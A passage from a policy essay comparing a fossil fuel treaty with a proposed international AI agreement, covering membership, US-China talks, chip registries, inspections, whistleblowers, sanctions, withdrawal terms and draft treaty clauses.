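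5. Chips supplied under this article shall remain in the regional sites, with connections too slow for large training runs. No party shall transfer the weights of these models to users.
6. No single party may suspend another's access. The parties may do so jointly if a country breaks the limits or leaves the agreement.

The access rule proposed for the wind-down would still let Washington switch off a model at once in an emergency. The sixth paragraph would strengthen that rule. The United States would probably resist the change, and might also refuse to put its companies' most valuable weights in foreign buildings. If so, negotiators could begin with models slightly behind the best, but not far behind, or countries would download open models instead.

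The clause would have the same weakness as Article IV, and in some ways a worse one. A civilian enrichment plant must do more work before it has material for a bomb, whereas an ordinary AI data centre can switch from running models to training them by changing its software. Unlike electricity from a reactor, which does not help an engineer design a weapon, a strong general model can also help a researcher design its successor, even if the connections between the chips running it are slow.

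AI access could be safer than nuclear assistance in one respect. A country that uses models at a jointly run site never has to possess the weights or learn how to train them, so it would have little to build on if it left the agreement. It would also lose services its hospitals and companies had come to depend on. Miller thinks this kind of pressure has discouraged countries with nuclear power from seeking a bomb. These protections apply mainly to countries without their own chips and developers. The United States and China would keep both, so for them the clause would mostly be a promise to share.

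## Who has to join, and how compliance is checked

Supporters of the fossil fuel treaty want willing governments to sign first, make new oil, gas and coal projects harder to defend, and draw in the largest producers later. An AI agreement can't simply copy that order, because one strong developer outside the agreement could build the system its members had promised not to build.

### Clubs and treaties

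*Pathways to an International Agreement to Leave Fossil Fuels in the Ground* (van Asselt and Newell, 2022) compares two ways to organise a limit on production. In a club, a few like-minded governments make promises that are not legally binding. A treaty has wide membership, legal duties, regular meetings and a secretariat.

| | Club | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Faster, with few governments and no ratification | Usually slower, though states negotiated the NPT in under three years |
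| Members | First movers, often with cities and companies | Most states, ideally including large producers |
| Force | Reputation | Law, which national courts can often apply |
| Pressure on outsiders | Weak | Stronger, through trade measures and access to funds |
| Fairness | Members may harm countries that had no say | Rich and poor countries can negotiate different duties |

Two clubs already exist. Britain and Canada promoted the Powering Past Coal Alliance, which grew from 27 members in 2017 to 165 by late 2021, including regions and businesses. Costa Rica and Denmark launched the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance in 2021, which governments can join before they are ready to stop drilling. Core members end new production and set a date for ending all production, associate members take smaller steps such as ending public finance for exploration abroad, and "friends" only sign a declaration.

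The coal alliance also shows the limits of clubs. Jewell and colleagues, quoted by Van Asselt and Newell, found that countries pledged to give up coal only when it cost them little. Wealthy countries with independent, transparent governments were more likely to join. Germany was an exception, since it had a large coal industry. The alliance covers only power stations, so a member can close its own and keep exporting coal.

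Van Asselt and Newell expect clubs to come first but think a treaty will eventually be necessary. Hareesh Kumar, Höhne and Geary (2026), in *Exploring Actionable Pathways for a TAFF Roadmap*, also favour a coalition of first movers. They think a framework including every country would achieve more in theory, but that governments would not agree to one now. Derler and colleagues list four places where formal talks on a fossil fuel treaty could start: the UN General Assembly, the UN climate convention, the UN Environment Assembly, or a separate process outside the UN.

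### What partial membership achieves

A small club can still reduce fossil fuel production. If members produce a share s of the world's output and cut it by a fraction c, and outsiders replace a fraction ℓ of the cut, world output falls by

s × c × (1 − ℓ)

If members with 10% of world output halve their production and outsiders replace half of the lost output, world output falls by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%. The countries at Santa Marta had about 20% of supply, so the same cut by all of them would lower world output by 5%. Each new member adds to the reduction, which is zero only if outsiders replace all of the lost output.

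For loss of control, where the harm comes from crossing a threshold, the members' share of AI development matters much less than how far behind the best outsider is. Let L be the time that outsider needs to reach today's frontier, and T the time the leader would have taken to get from there to a dangerous system. If the outsider's later progress is r times as fast as the leader's would have been, the agreement delays the dangerous system by

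L + T × (1/r − 1)

If the outsider moves as fast as the leader would have (r = 1), the delay equals L. An agreement that included every country except the United States would cover many developers but cause no delay if American companies kept their pace.

In 2025, Scher and colleagues gave estimates of about six months for an American halt and perhaps two years for a joint one without enforcement elsewhere. More recent measures suggest the first figure is still about right, or slightly too high. Finke uses a figure of around seven months for the American lead over China. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts China's Kimi K3.1 Pro only about three months behind the best public closed models on general benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a wider gap in cybersecurity. American companies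 also have stronger unreleased models, so their true lead may be longer.

| Who stops | Fossil fuels: fall in world output if members halve production and outsiders replace half | AI: delay if outsiders keep the leader's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Members with 10% of output | 2.5% | None, unless the leader is among them |
| Everyone except the leading country | Large | None |
| The United States alone | Depends on its share | About 3 to 7 months |
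| The United States and China | Depends on their share | Perhaps 2 years |
| Everyone | 50% | As long as the agreement holds |

The delay could be longer, because followers learn from the leaders' models and would have no stronger ones to copy if the leaders stopped. If a dangerous system is two years away at the leader's pace, and the outsider takes seven months to catch up and then progresses half as fast, the delay is 7 + 24 = 31 months. China also has worse hardware. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks it is "probably many years behind" in chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But researchers and investors might move from a country that stopped to one that didn't, and speed up its progress.

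The two-year estimate for a joint halt may now be too high. It assumes that a third country has to catch up by itself, but anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and continue training it. A company in the Gulf with enough chips could start a few months behind the frontier. A joint halt therefore needs export controls on chips from the start.

### The case for small states

Small states have started arms control efforts before. In 1958 Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons, proposed a UN resolution against their spread. The General Assembly unanimously adopted a version in 1961, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Small states could help start an AI agreement by drafting text, testing inspection methods in their own data centres and making it embarrassing for larger powers to refuse talks.

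Some smaller economies also have direct leverage over AI, which Vanuatu does not have over oil. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea are home to companies that the world's most advanced chip factories depend on. If the Dutch government stopped ASML from selling and servicing its machines, computing power would grow more slowly in every country. This leverage is the best argument for a club on AI. The Netherlands also co-hosted the first Santa Marta conference.

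But these economies would bear heavy costs, so the finding on coal pledges suggests they would be reluctant to move first. Taiwan and South Korea also rely on the United States for their defence. And if the supply of new chips stopped, developers would still have the millions of chips already in their possession.

A treaty of states without frontier developers could end up like the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Finke notes that 95 states have signed it, none of which has nuclear weapons. Many developing countries may also care more about access to AI than limits on it. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the organization promises to share AI with the developing world. Pakistan, a founding member that also belongs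 to the fossil fuel treaty group, told the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become a way of denying countries technology.

### The case for starting with Washington and Beijing

In the MIRI draft, the United States and China lead through the Executive Council. Two governments can negotiate faster than 190. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow, because the two countries have great influence and because only members could own large numbers of AI chips. If persuasion failed, the two could use sanctions.

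One objection is that two rivals would write the rules for everyone else and might use them to protect their own lead. Van Asselt and Newell raise a similar concern about clubs whose decisions affect countries that have no vote. The MIRI draft would let other states join the Council's discussions only if the Council chose them.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as a party to the agreement. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is also outside the NPT, yet considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States. Taiwan could treat an AI agreement's rules on chips the same way.

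Any clause that limits training should probably start with the United States and China. Smaller states can prepare the text and the inspections, but the limits should take effect only when both the United States and China have ratified them. Drafters should avoid adding more countries to that condition, because the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests required ratification by 44 named states and still has not entered into force.

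If the two governments do not yet believe a halt is necessary, they could first build the ability to carry one out. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call this an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to stop dangerous development if governments decide to. A government that doubts the risk of losing control of AI might still want these tools against terrorism. But companies would continue to train stronger models while governments prepared.

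### What the two governments said in autumn 2026

On 20 September, before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that the United States proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. China's state news agency said only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks did not cover American chip export controls.

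President Trump publicly rejected limits on AI, telling the UN General Assembly that the United States would not accept any "globalist scheme" to control it. On the morning of the summit he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two leaders nevertheless agreed to create this channel. According to the Chinese account described in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*, the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent misuse.

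Bessent added on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

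Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi repeated the call for human control. The next day, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. But Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how this would work. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

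None of these announcements would limit training, require chip counts or allow inspections. An outsider also can't tell whether a human approved a military decision, so the Shenzhen understanding depends entirely on trust. The alert channel is more useful, though it depends on each government reporting its own failures. MIRI's draft lists hotlines between the two governments among the steps they could take immediately, and officials who handle small incidents together may find it easier to discuss inspections later.

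Amodei proposed to the Security Council that governments start with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to check one another's promises, followed by a global alert system. Like the Fossil Fuel Treaty's approach, this plan starts with what is easy, but it would include the largest powers from the beginning.

Trump resists a slowdown on the grounds that it would help China catch up. The US lead is only a few months, so this is a fair objection to a pause by the US alone, but it doesn't apply to a joint pause that both sides can verify. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

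### Reports, registries and help for laggards

A fossil fuel treaty could rely mainly on openness. Governments would report their production and plans, and independent experts or other governments would review the reports. But self-reporting has limits. Finke notes that parties to the Paris Agreement had to submit new climate plans by February 2025, and only 57 of 194 had done so by September.

In 2022, the research groups Carbon Tracker and Global Energy Monitor launched a public registry of fossil fuel fields and mines. Such a registry makes false reports easier to spot, because satellites can photograph the sites and buyers keep their own records of what they import. A country would find it very hard to hide a new oil field for the decades it takes to pay back the investment.

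Many environmental treaties offer help before punishment when a country fails to comply. Derler and colleagues describe a range of responses that begins with training and action plans and ends with suspended rights and trade sanctions. Van Asselt and Newell propose helping governments that are unable to comply and penalising those that are unwilling. Poor countries that depend heavily on fossil fuels might be exempt from penalties.

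Help would also be useful in an AI agreement, since many governments do not know how many AI chips their companies and universities own. But patience is riskier with AI than with fossil fuels, because someone could train a banned model on a large hidden cluster in the meantime.

### Chip tracking and inspections

The chip register in the MIRI draft would list chips' locations and, where possible, their serial numbers. Owners would have to announce any transfer at least 14 days in advance and wait for approval. If chips went missing in transit, inspectors could use these records to start tracing them.

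They would then have to check what the chips are doing. Inspectors could work on site, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and limit the speed of connections between chips. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already does this kind of continuous monitoring at nuclear sites, using more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

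Inspectors could also ask an operator to declare every job its chips perform and then rerun a random sample to see whether the results match. If each of n false declarations has a probability p of being in the sample, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an operator disguised a banned training run as 300 ordinary jobs, inspectors could rerun 1% of all jobs and have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 300. This works only on chips the inspectors know about.

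The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected secret sites. The host country would have to grant access within 24 hours, and each country could face up to 20 inspections a year. A developer could delete or move a model in that time, but could hardly remove 10,000 chips unnoticed, particularly since other governments may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it.

However, the Executive Council must approve every challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory while they are on the Council. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Even so, no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because governments feared retaliation or an embarrassing mistake. An AI agreement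 should let inspections proceed without the inspected country's vote, and schedule some at random so that being inspected does not imply suspicion.

### Whistleblowers

People who work in a military data centre can see activity there that satellites can't. The MIRI draft would forbid retaliation against anyone who reports a violation in good faith, cancel secrecy contracts that prevent such reports, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The NPT has no such protections. Scher and colleagues also considered paying whistleblowers, but left this out of the draft because governments might see it as bribing their citizens to betray them.

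The formula for catching false declarations also gives the chance that a whistleblower will expose a secret project. If 200 people work on a secret training run and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 87%. For five researchers looking for a better algorithm, it is 5%. Whistleblowers therefore help more to enforce limits on large training runs than bans on research.

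The 1% is only an illustration, and the true figure would vary between countries. An American engineer could probably talk to a journalist or lawyer, whereas a Chinese engineer whose family could not leave the country would take a far greater risk. American officials might reasonably worry that whistleblowers would expose American violations more often than Chinese ones.

### What inspectors can verify today

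The table shows which sites Scher and colleagues think governments could find, and how long each site would need for a banned run, assuming its H100s work at 40% of top speed.

| Hidden H100s | Approximate power | Could other governments find them? | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 megawatts | Yes | 7 hours | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 15 megawatts | Probably | 3 days | 10 months |
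| 1,000 | 1.5 megawatts | Unclear | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.15 megawatts | With difficulty | 10 months | 79 years |

Governments could enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP mostly with satellites, power records and ordinary intelligence work. They could not yet enforce MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP this way, because a thousand chips in an ordinary industrial building could exceed it in a month. Enforcing the stricter limit would depend on sales records, whistleblowers and police work in each country.

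Tracking newly made chips is feasible now if the few companies that produce them cooperate. Inspectors at a declared site could also use network traffic to tell training from inference, but they can't yet do this reliably from a distance.

Scher and colleagues say it is much harder to tell whether an existing AI is doing dangerous work, such as research towards its successor, than whether someone is training a new one. In August 2025 they thought existing models were too weak for this to matter much. Models have since become far better at research, so an agreement signed now would need more monitoring of inference than their draft includes.

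### Sanctions and force

Under the MIRI draft, a country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with up to ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft's Executive Council could then demand more monitoring, order the country to give up chips, or call for sanctions. Members could restrict trade, freeze assets and impose visa bans.

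The draft would allow members, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb facilities if they had credible evidence that superintelligence was being developed there, and other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025. They argue that stating the threat openly strengthens deterrence and lets the agreement set limits, such as a ban on annexing territory.

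These measures might stop a small country. They are much less credible against the United States or China, because both have nuclear weapons and each could block the Council from acting against it. Neither is likely to accept an attack on its territory just because it signed a promise. Barnett and Scher themselves rate the risk of war as high if countries restrain one another's AI projects mainly by threatening sabotage. The agreement would hold between the United States and China only if each believed that, if it restarted, the other would soon follow and both would be worse off.

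Sanctions have similar limits. The United States could cut China off from chips, but it already does much of this without an agreement. To keep sanctions available as a threat, it would have to relax some restrictions while China complied. American officials who think the controls protect the US lead would probably object.

### Leaving the agreement

Most arms control treaties let a country leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The notice period is three months for the Biological Weapons Convention, six months for the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms, a year for the Paris Agreement and two years for the Washington Naval Treaty. The United States has twice given notice that it would leave the Paris Agreement, which continued without it, but an AI agreement would probably not survive an American departure.

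The MIRI draft requires a country to give 12 months' notice before it leaves. During that year, it would have to help the others confirm that it could not build a dangerous system afterwards, by giving up or disabling its large clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. Even after leaving, it could still be a target for sabotage or attack if it began banned work. Scher and colleagues want leaving to be difficult because one departure could restart the race, and they note that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT.

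Finke proposes four months' notice for withdrawal because of a different danger. A country outside the agreement could obtain enough chips for a training run at the limit and start building a data centre, and members would then need time to leave and stay ahead of it. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could let the outsider overtake them. About 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods. If no outsider could realistically catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

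A similar fear ended the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. When the United States left in 2002, President George W. Bush said the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles, both threats from outside the agreement.

For an AI agreement, making members wait twelve months before they can leave is safer than making them wait four. A large chip owner that could leave after four months and keep its chips might finish a banned training run within days. Members should respond to an outsider together, for example by cutting off its chip supply, because a member that leaves to stay ahead of the outsider creates a second race.

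A government prepared to leave the agreement to protect its supreme interests would be unlikely to hand over its chips first, which is the weak point in MIRI's terms. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that their draft does not adopt. For instance, chips could need regular permission from several countries to keep working, or the United States and China could each install switches that permanently disable the other's clusters. These measures would make the promise to hand over chips enforceable, but they would also give hackers and hostile governments a way to shut down hospitals and banks that use those chips. Joint permission that expires slowly would be less dangerous than a switch that one country could use immediately.

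The rules on membership, inspection and departure could read:

1. The limits in this agreement shall take effect when both the United States and China have ratified it.
2. No party shall supply AI chips or the equipment to make them to a country or territory that does not accept the same limits and inspections.
3. Each party shall report serious AI incidents to the others within [number] hours.
4. Any party may request an inspection of a suspected site. The host shall grant access within 24 hours unless every other member of the Executive Council objects. Inspectors shall also visit [number] sites a year chosen at random.
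5. A party may leave after 12 months' notice. It shall keep to the limits during that time and, before it leaves, place its large clusters under joint control or disable them.
6. If a country outside the agreement prepares a banned training run, the parties shall meet within seven days to agree on a joint response.
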